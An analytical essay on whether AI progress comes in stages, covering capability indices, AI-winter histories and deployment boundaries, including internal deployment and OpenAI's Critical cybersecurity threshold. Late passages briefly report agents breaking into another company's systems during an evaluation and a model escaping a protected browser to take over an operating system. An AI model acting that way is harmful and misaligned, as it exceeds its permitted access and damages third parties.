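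However, a network's behaviour and its internal mechanisms do not always change together. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, after a long delay, suddenly begins to solve new ones. Barez and colleagues report that in modular arithmetic, the general solution forms gradually inside the network during the delay. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. This makes it less likely that the change is an artefact of one scoring rule, but the measures all come from the same small models, so they do not confirm it independently.

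*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. This dispute has limited bearing on whether AI progress as a whole has stages. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks can rise smoothly even if models acquire every skill abruptly, provided the skills arrive at different times, so one sudden ability does not establish a new stage for the field. The index bends only if skills start to arrive faster or slower, or if the way it measures them changes.

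### Two pictures of the same progress

The forum post that compared ECI points with IQ points raises the broader objection that AI capability has no agreed interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, every one-unit step is the same size. Without one, we can say that a model improved but not that it improved twice as much as the model before it. Claiming that progress sped up means comparing the sizes of steps, which requires an interval scale or at least a good reason to trust the units.

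In the paper behind the ECI, Epoch AI models each benchmark score as σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. It later used the same formula for individual mathematics questions. The predicted scores stay the same if every *C* and *D* shifts by the same amount, or if they all double while every α halves. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of zero and an α of one. This choice is harmless because a gain twice as large as another on one such scale is twice as large on any other, just as with temperature changes in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

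The choice of σ, the S-shaped curve fitted to the scores, matters more. On a benchmark with an α of one, moving from 27 to 50 percent counts as a gain of one unit, and moving from 27 to 88 percent counts as three. Another S-shaped curve might fit about as well and give different gains. According to the post, this would change the details more than the broad picture.

The relationship between the ECI and METR's time horizon shows how much the choice of scale can affect a chart. Epoch AI found that exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) predicts a model's horizon in minutes fairly well (*R*² = 0.85). The table applies this formula to four models, with *C* in the paper's original units instead of the published index's.

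| Model | Estimated ability | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.37 units, and so is the step from o1 to GPT-5. In minutes, the earlier step adds 11 and the later one 135. Steady progress of 0.55 units a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the best models, becomes a horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year. Someone who sees the straight line may expect gradual change, while someone who sees the exponential may expect a takeoff, although both charts show almost the same information. (The match is only approximate. METR's own estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 30 minutes, twice the predicted value.)

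According to the post, hours probably don't measure ability directly. If they did, the increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. The post suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so each doubling of the horizon might be an equal step in ability. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the straight line is right either.

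### A possible shared artefact in 2024

Benchmark designers want tests that separate current models, since a test that all models pass or all models fail can't be used to compare them. Many new benchmarks since 2024 focus on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. By the post's estimate, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models start to solve problems in the newer benchmarks.

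Epoch AI's method estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, so it should correct for this. But the correction relies on every benchmark following the same S-shaped curve. Epoch AI also thinks it has probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models yet do well on them. That could inflate the scores of the newest models.

METR's measure may have a similar problem, because METR joined a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones. The short tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter, and models' scores began to rise faster at about the point where they had mastered them. On a long task, as with the ten steps in the first example, a small gain in reliability on each step produces a large gain in overall success. A steady rise in reliability could therefore produce a bend where the two sets meet. If so, the breaks that Epoch AI found on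 the two measures in 2024 would partly have the same cause, and each would only weakly confirm the other.

According to the post, this explanation is unproven. When Epoch AI simulated data with no acceleration, its detection method still reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average, which is another reason for caution.

### What survives a change of scale

Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot change which of two models is better or when a model set a record. The order and dates are enough to show that models kept improving through 2024, but not that they improved faster.

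Some comparisons of speed also don't depend on the choice of scale. Suppose ability is *C* and a chart shows *f*(*C*), where *f* is any smooth, rising function. The line on the chart rises at the rate *f*′(*C*) × d*C*/d*t*. For two groups of models at the same level of ability, *f*′(*C*) is the same, so it cancels out of the ratio of their speeds. The choice of scale therefore can't explain the faster pace of reasoning models over the small range where their scores overlap with those of other models. It could affect a comparison of the record's pace before and after April 2024, because the later models were at higher levels, where the units may be a different size. The comparison between reasoning models and other models could also still be wrong if the tests themselves favour reasoning models.

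A better reply is to use quantities with natural units, such as time, money and error rates. An hour is the same length for a weak model and a strong one, so we can meaningfully ask whether the time horizon began to double faster. People differ in how long they take on a task, but if everyone were twice as fast on every task, the horizon would halve at every date and its doubling time would stay the same. Differences in speed could create a bend in the trend only if they varied with the length of the task.

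Natural units still do not determine what counts as equal progress. In the ten-step example, a model that makes an error on 10 percent of steps has an even chance of completing about 6.6 steps in a row. At 5 percent the figure is about 13.5 steps, and at 2.5 percent about 27. One forecaster can correctly say that each improvement removes fewer errors than the last, and another that each roughly doubles the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing. Money has the same limit as a measure. Revenue shows how much customers pay for AI, which may be what an investor wants to know, but it depends on prices and sales as well as ability.

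The strongest reply to the objection would be a break that appears on several independently built measures. The ECI and the time horizon are only partly independent, since they rate many of the same models, use the same S-shaped curve and draw heavily on programming. They are also closely related, so a bend in one should usually show up in the other. A break that also appeared on an old benchmark whose questions had not changed, or in error rates in ordinary work, would be more convincing.

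Data from developers that lag behind the frontier could help distinguish between the explanations. If the join between METR's short and long tasks caused the bend, each developer's progress should appear to speed up when its models reach the same score, even if they reach it a year after the leading models. If training for reasoning caused it, progress should speed up when the developer adopts that training, whatever its models score at the time.

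## AI history told as eras, seasons and waves

Some histories of AI borrow the pattern of their stages from another subject, such as geology or the weather. The pattern may still fit AI's progress, but to find out, someone has to decide which measurements would show a fit and then check them.

### A geological timescale

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides AI history since 1943 into five eras and names most of them after stages in the history of life.

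| Era | Years | Event that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Abiogenesis | 1943–1956 | Dartmouth conference |
| Paleozoic (symbolic) | 1956–1986 | Collapse of expert systems |
| Mesozoic (statistical) | 1986–2012 | AlexNet |
| Cenozoic | 2012–2017 | The Transformer |
| Generative AI | 2017 onward | None yet |

The Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field. Expert systems are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Baciak and colleagues also split the generative era into four epochs, with boundaries at GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and o1 in September 2024.

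Baciak and colleagues claim that AI has progressed through "punctuated equilibrium", a pattern that the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed for evolution in 1972. Eldredge and Gould argued that a species changes little for most of its existence, and that most change happens in short bursts when new species branch off.

Geologists drew the boundaries of the real Mesozoic from fossils, which change abruptly in the rocks at two mass extinctions. The AI version has no comparable evidence for its boundaries. Baciak and colleagues define a boundary between eras as an innovation that made the previous approach secondary, but a conference and the collapse of expert systems are hardly innovations of that kind.

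They also argue that transitions now come much faster, because the early eras were decades apart while transitions within the generative era are only a year or so apart. But this compares eras with epochs, and they divided only the latest era into epochs. Dividing the years from 1956 to 1986 as finely would produce short gaps there too.

The scheme's next stage, Noogenesis, would begin when AI systems can redesign themselves and change their own goals.

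### An entropy test without measurements

Baciak and colleagues do propose a numerical test for a transition. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of all AI use that goes to a particular system in a particular setting, such as a country or type of institution. The entropy of the market is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

which is high when use is spread evenly and low when one system dominates. A transition happens when *H* rises faster than a critical rate, λ.

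They give no value for λ, do not measure *H* at any date, and leave "full empirical calibration to future work". But they state that ChatGPT's launch far exceeded the critical rate and that the spread of AI agents in early 2026 did not reach it. After DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value in a day. The abstract lists R1 among the events that began an epoch, but the taxonomy places it four months into an epoch that o1 had opened.

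The test may also miss some of the largest changes. Suppose ten systems each have a tenth of all use, so the entropy *H* is 2.30. If one of them then takes 91 percent and leaves 1 percent to each of the others, *H* drops to 0.50. One system now dominates the market, but the test records no transition because entropy fell. ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, could well have lowered entropy in this way.

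Baciak and colleagues cite the speed-up that Epoch AI dated to April 2024 as outside support. That date falls in the middle of their third epoch, 16 months after ChatGPT and five months before o1, and not at any of their boundaries. They note that the speed-up came before o1 and attribute it to a broader shift that included more reinforcement learning. That explanation is reasonable, but it would be a reason to start the new epoch in spring 2024.

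The speed-up also doesn't fit their theory. Punctuated equilibrium predicts long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts, but in Epoch AI's fit, the record rose steadily before the break and has risen faster ever since.

### Winters and summers

The most familiar stages in AI history are seasons. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, define an AI winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress. These can move separately, so each needs its own data. Research budgets would show funding, and press coverage or the membership of professional societies would show interest. Progress is harder to measure, but test results or training compute would be a start. (OpenAI found little sign of either winters or booms in its compute figures, which left out expert systems.)

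*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues, 2018), a white paper for a British research network, dates the first winter to 1974–1980 and the second to 1987–1993. It starts a third spring in 2000 and assigns the years from 1993 to 1997 to no season. Its evidence for the winters is a list of events. Before the first, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damaging review of AI, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, withdrew money from speech recognition. At the start of the second, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. The white paper also charts patents and scientific papers, but only from 1995, which is too late to test either winter.

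The historian Thomas Haigh looked at other records and concluded that the first AI winter never happened. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Haigh, 2023) describes AI organisations, conference attendance and class enrolment all growing in the 1970s. In lecture slides, Haigh reports that membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, grew from 1,241 in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to 3,500 in 1978, or about 23 percent a year.

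Some laboratories did lose funding. According to the podcast network TWiT, Haigh found a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and thinks the idea of a general freeze came mainly from insiders at such places. A historian would probably find a winter in those laboratories' budgets but a boom in SIGART membership, which nearly tripled. Membership measures only interest, and its share of all computer scientists would be more informative because computing was growing too. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with a period of reduced interest.

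Haigh does accept a later winter. His next column for Communications of the ACM describes a government-funded bubble in expert systems during the 1980s, followed by a two-decade slump. But he doesn't seem to think that research stalled during the slump. His column about those years, *Between the Booms*, is subtitled "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting."

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 published drawings of AI's summers and winters and put them on one scale, giving each drawing's highest point a score of +10 and its lowest a score of −10. This makes the drawings easy to compare, but it can make a mild dip look as deep as a severe winter. The combined picture shows a winter from 1995 to 2010, and Haigh probably also places 2005 in a winter. Andreu Perez and colleagues place 2005 five years into AI's third spring.

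The drawings also left out a busy area of research, software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. Many researchers in the early 2000s hoped to build agents that could read and reason about web pages. Google Scholar has 463 results for "software agents" from 1990 to 1994, 6,320 from 1995 to 1999 and 15,700 from 2000 to 2004. These raw counts include duplicates, and scientists were publishing more papers of every kind. But in Google Books, which measures a phrase as a share of all text, "software agents" became nine times as common between the early 1990s and the early 2000s. Growth in one area doesn't show that the whole field was thriving, but it makes a general standstill less likely.

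Pitkäranta and Hyvönen offer a possible explanation from Ora Lassila, one of the researchers behind the project. He suggested that AI had such a bad reputation at the time that people called their work "software agents" or "knowledge representation" instead. If so, the belief that AI had failed created some of the evidence for a winter, because researchers kept working on the same problems under other names. The charts by Andreu Perez and colleagues could have missed some of this work, since they count only papers and patents that mention AI or a related term such as machine learning.

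### A 30-year cycle and the hype cycle

Some authors claim that the booms and disappointments follow a regular pattern. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, finds that dramatic successes ran into philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties in 1958, 1988 and 2018, "almost to the clock". Chauvet's evidence is what researchers and their critics wrote.

The year 1988 fits well, because two of the best-known critiques of neural networks and symbolic AI appeared then. The other dates fit less well. Chauvet's main critic for 1958 is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but Dreyfus published the relevant essay, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965. The book that Chauvet credits with ending early work on neural networks came out in 1969. If the first cycle began in either of those years, it lasted about 20 years. Lighthill's 1973 review doesn't fit the cycle, and 2018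 is just the year Chauvet was writing. Even if all three dates were right, they would give only two intervals.

Dreyfus had already described a "recurrent pattern" in AI, in which early success gives way to unexpected difficulties. He was writing about separate areas such as translation and game playing, years before the first supposed winter. The story of boom and disappointment was thus in print before most of the events that people now use it to explain. Later writers could have imposed it on the facts, though this doesn't prove that they did.

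Forecasters also use AI's boom-and-bust history. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert-system boom with the current boom in language models, looks for both similarities and differences, and projects possible outcomes. One well-documented bust suggests useful questions, such as whether customers can afford to maintain what they bought, but is a weak basis for estimating how likely another bust is.

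The best-known general version of the story is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, a new technology attracts attention, rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presents it as a way for companies to decide when to adopt a technology.

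As Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain, the curve is the sum of a bell-shaped curve for people's expectations and an S-curve for the technology's maturity. The sum has a peak, a trough and a plateau only if excitement fades before the technology has improved much. With different timing there may be no trough, and if the technology never matures, there is no recovery. The two curves also have no common unit, so their relative sizes are arbitrary.

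Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center says the hype cycle is "not specifically based on data", although Gartner's placements often match the opinions of other elite observers. That agreement is weak support, because those observers may have read Gartner's reports. The critic David Gerard objects that the model doesn't account for technologies that don't follow it.

Gerard also traces the idea to a small-magazine article by a writer named Fosdick, who admits he never quantified it. According to Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, later research has only sketched how the two curves interact, so it gives firms and investors little guidance on when to adopt or drop a technology.

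Software agents show how expectations can fall while research grows. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that information companies that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". By 1999 Nwana and a co-author had decided that expectations had been too high. Yet the Google Scholar count of publications on agents more than doubled over the next five years. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen say that agents and neural networks have each been through the hype cycle several times. An analyst who restarts the cycle whenever interest in a technology returns can fit it to almost any history, though their description may still be fair.

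### Testing 2022 against ordinary months

If famous launches divide AI history, a break in the data should fit better at those dates than at others. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, tested this for four milestones in 2022: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. They ran the same test on placebo dates in the other eight months of the year, which had no chosen event.

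Their model predicts the monthly number of US patent documents published in eight areas of AI and a monthly index of Google searches for 20 AI terms. For each month of 2022, they fitted one model to the 12 months before and the 12 months after together, then a separate model to each half, and compared the predictions. The joint score puts the improvements on patents and searches on a common scale and adds them. A positive score means that splitting the data improved the predictions overall.

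| Month of 2022 | Milestone | Gain on patents | Gain on searches | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | | 10.29 | −0.044 | 0.358 |
| April | DALL-E 2 | 4.51 | −0.023 | 0.130 |
| March | | 1.66 | −0.039 | −0.077 |
| September | | −5.75 | 0.011 | −0.145 |
| October | AI Bill of Rights | −47.71 | 0.028 | −1.656 |
| June | | −37.01 | −0.054 | −2.111 |
| January | | −39.88 | 0.039 | −2.232 |
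| July | | −72.43 | 0.010 | −2.980 |
| August | Stable Diffusion | −94.65 | 0.003 | −3.130 |
| December | | −127.85 | 0.038 | −3.414 |
| November | ChatGPT | −99.10 | 0.014 | −3.711 |
| May | | −165.09 | 0.036 | −7.498 |

February, a placebo month, came first, and ChatGPT's month came 11th of 12. The milestones scored −2.09 on average and the placebo months −2.26, which is almost no difference. Rafe and Das conclude that there was no robust break at any milestone. (They state that no milestone was in the top three, but DALL-E 2 was second. Some of the ranks they print also don't follow their own scores, though February is first and ChatGPT 11th either way.)

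Splitting the data made the predictions worse for ten of the twelve months, so the order of those months means little. With only 12 months of data in each half, a model may miss even a real change.

The patent series could hardly show any effect of ChatGPT. Rafe and Das count patent documents by publication date, and the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Applications that ChatGPT inspired would have started to appear in mid-2024, but the data end in December 2023.

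Patents also determined which month ranked first. On searches alone, January ranks first, December second, November fifth and February 11th. ChatGPT came out on the last day of November, so December may be the better date for it. Because January still ranks higher, this is not good evidence for a break at ChatGPT, but it is a much less negative result than 11th place.

Searches measure attention, which can surge without any change in the technology or in people's opinions of it. The index also measures attention to ChatGPT only roughly, because Rafe and Das reduced the 20 search terms to their main shared pattern, which tracks broad interest in AI. They left out a second pattern that picked up the later surge of interest in generative AI.

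The placebo months are also not clean comparisons, because neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 months and all twelve windows include ChatGPT's launch. There are too few of them as well. Even if ChatGPT's month had come first, the result would not have met the usual 5 percent standard for significance, because a month picked at random would come first one time in twelve.

However, Rafe and Das also tracked how much the fitted links between patents and searches changed at each split, and the change was largest at ChatGPT's launch. They did not include this measure in the score. A large change in the links without better predictions may be noise, but it is a reason not to treat the test as proof that nothing happened. Rafe and Das call the analysis exploratory.

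### Periods as a historian's tool

Historians can defend dividing the past into periods without claiming that history follows a law or that booms come at regular intervals. A period groups events that explain one another. For example, the phrase "expert-system boom" connects the companies that sold specialised AI computers with the large research programmes that Japan and the United States were funding, and helps a reader see why both ran into trouble within a few years of each other.

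Historians can also correct periods of this kind. The medievalist Jacques Le Goff argued in his last book that historians need periods, but that the Renaissance was not a separate period because the Middle Ages lasted until the eighteenth century. Haigh similarly accepts one of AI's winters but rejects the one placed in the 1970s. Where to divide a history is partly a matter of convenience, but calling the 1970s a winter is a factual claim, and SIGART's membership records count against it.

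This defence covers part of what Baciak and colleagues do. They call their taxonomy "descriptive", and a reader may well find it handy to start a chapter with ChatGPT. But they also offer the entropy test as an early-warning system, and they predict that the next transition will come from a well-coordinated group of specialised models instead of a larger model. A convenient way of arranging the past doesn't support these forecasts. The warning system also can't work until someone measures *H* and sets a value for λ.

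## Deployment as a boundary between stages

A common simplification divides the future of AI into a sequence of pre-deployment, deployment and takeoff, but these are different kinds of thing. Pre-deployment means that a company has not yet released a particular model. Deployment is the company's decision to release it. Takeoff is a claim about how fast AI progress is going.

The release of a model and a speedup in AI progress can each happen without the other. Companies could release models for decades without a takeoff, and progress could speed up because of a model that nobody outside the company has used. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a numerical threshold for speed that OpenAI could reach without releasing anything. One way to reach the framework's top level for AI self-improvement is to make a full generation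 of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

The whole field also doesn't enter a deployment stage together, since even one company can have some models before deployment and others after it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company had already released GPT-5.6 when it was testing Astra, a stronger model, and holding back training runs for later versions of Astra.

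### Two published schemes

Two published schemes define their stages more carefully. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the forecasting literature for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the start of societal transformation. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

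| What has happened | Three-stage scheme | Four-stage scheme |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system can do a task | Capability existence | Invention |
| A developer has built a usable product | Operational deployment | Innovation |
| A person or firm has decided to use it | Operational deployment | Adoption |
| Use spreads, and habits, firms and laws adapt | No separate stage | Diffusion |
| Productivity, jobs or national security measurably change | Societal transformation | No separate stage |

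The three-stage scheme mainly keeps readers from confusing the date AI gains a capability with the date that capability affects the economy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, so both predictions could be right.

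They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but its estimates are too unstable to be strong evidence of how long deployment will take. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. That gap is 69 years, but in the previous survey, a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. The review also lists the difference between the two questions as an example of how wording affects answers.

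The four-stage scheme also separates methods from applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam tests knowledge much more than the practical work of a lawyer. The scheme separates access from use as well. People can have a product for years before they learn to work with it, and their employers may take longer still to reorganise around it. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps with AI as early adoption.

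### How long the gaps last

Both schemes rely on the history of electricity. According to Sarma and colleagues, productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David to explain the delay. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little, and the large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

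This is good evidence that a gap can last for decades, but the two schemes do not confirm each other, because both rely on David's research and the RAND review cites Narayanan and Kapoor among its sources for the delay. The evidence also comes from a single technology, which required factory owners to rebuild their factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more recent evidence from AI itself. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,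 which doctors do when they suspect an infection. The example shows why hospitals should be cautious, but caution may not explain every case in the collection, since some users may have kept the old methods because they worked about as well.

An August 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Because most of them used it rarely, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A forecaster could use the first figure to date mass adoption to 2024, or the second to conclude that mass adoption had hardly begun.

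### Whether AI can shorten them

Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the gaps will be as long for AI as they were for electricity. Developers can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT gained users very quickly in its first two months, and sufficiently capable systems might help deploy themselves. Self-deployment has no historical precedent, so we can't rule it out based on past delays. But it is still only a possibility, and the review doesn't estimate its size.

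Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reject ChatGPT's fast start as evidence of fast diffusion, an objection they summarise as "deployment is not diffusion". ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but they argue that this is too short a time for people to change how they work, and that the first users were mostly curious early adopters. By their account, the next 100 million took about a year, so growth fell from 50 million new users a month to roughly 8 million.

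One of the guide's examples supports both sides. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Use then rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose the model automatically. The delay shows that people can have access to a tool without using it, but the rise shows that a better product can remove some barriers quickly, without decades of reorganisation. The example is probably weaker evidence about slower changes, such as redesigning a job or amending a law.

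The stages also overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop in which developers build a product, learn from how people use it, and improve it. For self-driving cars, this took more than two decades because companies had to limit the risk at each round of testing on real roads. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours by playing against itself. A short summary can make the loop look like a strict sequence, as when the legal review site Jotwell describes invention, innovation and diffusion as "three distinct acts", with diffusion still "a distant goal".

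The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption is evidence against a sudden boundary, but the essay is right that a slow change can still produce a stage that differs in kind. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

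### An order borrowed from computers and the web

Other deployment schemes come from an explicit analogy. In *Better Future through AI* (2019), Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues found the same four phases in the histories of computing and the web. Companies first agree on standards, then non-experts become able to use the technology, then consumers begin to create with it, and finally it becomes part of the basic infrastructure. They predicted that AI would go through the same phases in the same order.

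The pattern is loose even by the researchers' own dates. In computing, they mark the first three phases with the IBM PC in 1981, the Macintosh in 1984 and the iPhone in 2007. One phase lasted three years and the next 23, so the scheme is little help in predicting when AI will move from one phase to another. The order rests on two examples. The researchers looked for phases common to both and included no technology that developed differently.

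The scheme still has practical consequences, because they attach a policy to each phase. For the consumer phase, they advise governments to watch and learn before regulating, because they think early regulation of Facebook and YouTube would have stifled creativity. A government that accepted the analogy might delay regulating AI because of a phase that nobody had found in data about AI.

### Models at work before release

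AI companies use their models for useful work before customers can buy them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic also reported that the model made its staff four times as productive on average. OpenAI said its researchers used Codex, its programming system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

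These are the companies' own claims, and a fourfold gain in staff productivity need not make research four times as fast, because experiments still take time and computing power. But even a much smaller gain would mean that a model can influence its successors before it is released.

Researchers define internal deployment differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, so it ends when the company releases the model. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does certain important jobs inside the laboratory, such as AI research, safety testing or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. Their definition has no boundary at release, which seems right for their purpose, because a model that writes code for its successor can cause the same problems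 in that work whether or not customers can also use it.

An internal model may also differ from the public one. Kwon and Casper note that companies use versions that comply with any request, and may allow internal systems to edit code or start training runs. Staff can keep adjusting such a system without declaring a new version. An outsider trying to date the start of internal deployment may therefore find only a gradual increase in what the model does and can access.

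Release can be gradual as well. OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available soon after September 1, 2026, but to limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. More people working on defence would get access later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model therefore has different deployment dates for different users and abilities. Effects outside the company can also start before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

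These cases complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. If deployment means release to customers, the claim misses a lot of what happened in 2026. The claim fits better if deployment includes internal use, but then deployment happens partly within development. The break-in during testing does not fit easily with either definition.

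Release can also come too early to mark a new stage in the economy. The guide cites a survey in which 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Chatbots were available throughout and improving quickly, but this use barely grew. The figures cover one profession and are now old, so they can't establish the pace of adoption in 2026. They do show that a forecaster may learn little about use at work from a release date.

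### What the law counts as deployment

Kwon and Casper argue that regulators inherited their idea of deployment from ordinary products. A manufacturer develops a product, puts it on the market and then has to follow certain rules. This idea assumes that development and deployment happen at different times, and that the risks come from customers using the product. Neither assumption fits a model that its developer already uses internally.

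One comparison covers four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those used only for scientific research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly address internal use but leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only after external release.

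The same model could therefore count as deployed under one law and as still in development under another. A rule that applied only at release would also give companies a reason to keep strong models in-house for longer. If they did, the law would have lengthened a stage that its drafters assumed already existed. This is a prediction about incentives, and the four texts can't show that any company has responded this way.

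Other industries show that regulators can use boundaries other than market entry. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must submit plans and results to the regulator before and during trials, and that nuclear plants have inspectors on site. A law can also set a limit on training compute instead of using the word "deployment". Sarma and colleagues consider such limits comparatively easy to observe but crude, because models trained with the same compute can differ in ability.

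### Thresholds that change what a company does

Companies can create stages through their own rules too. OpenAI's framework rates a dangerous capability as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

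Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and security controls while it is developing one. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate standards. Release is therefore still an important boundary at the High level, but it does not determine when the main duties begin at the Critical level.

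The number of levels is partly a convention. When OpenAI announced this version of the framework, it said that it had streamlined its levels to two, which "map to specific operational commitments". But because of those commitments, reaching a level should change what the company does, and outsiders can check at least some of the changes.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On September 1, it announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. In the weeks before the announcement, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening its protections. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

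None of this requires a jump in ability. A person gains new legal rights at 18 without being much different from the day before, and a company can change its conduct when a steadily improving series of models crosses a threshold. OpenAI describes Astra as a significant advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, cannot show whether ability jumped or kept rising at the old pace. OpenAI based its decision partly on expert assessments, in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of an operating system. Such demonstrations can show that a model meets the definition of Critical, but not that its ability rose faster than the earlier trend.

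The change in conduct is also less sudden than the official dates suggest. Before it had a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" that level. It set out stronger safeguards for biology in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold. With Astra, the delays began several weeks before the official date of September 1, while the company only suspected that the model might be Critical. By the time it confirmed this, it also considered the safeguards good enough for release.

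The seven months between the first High model and the first Critical one don't measure the speed of progress either, because the two definitions describe different abilities and there is no unit for the distance between them. OpenAI also "treated" the February model as High, but concluded after testing that Astra met the Critical threshold. If the High label was a precaution and the Critical label a finding, the interval would look longer than it was.

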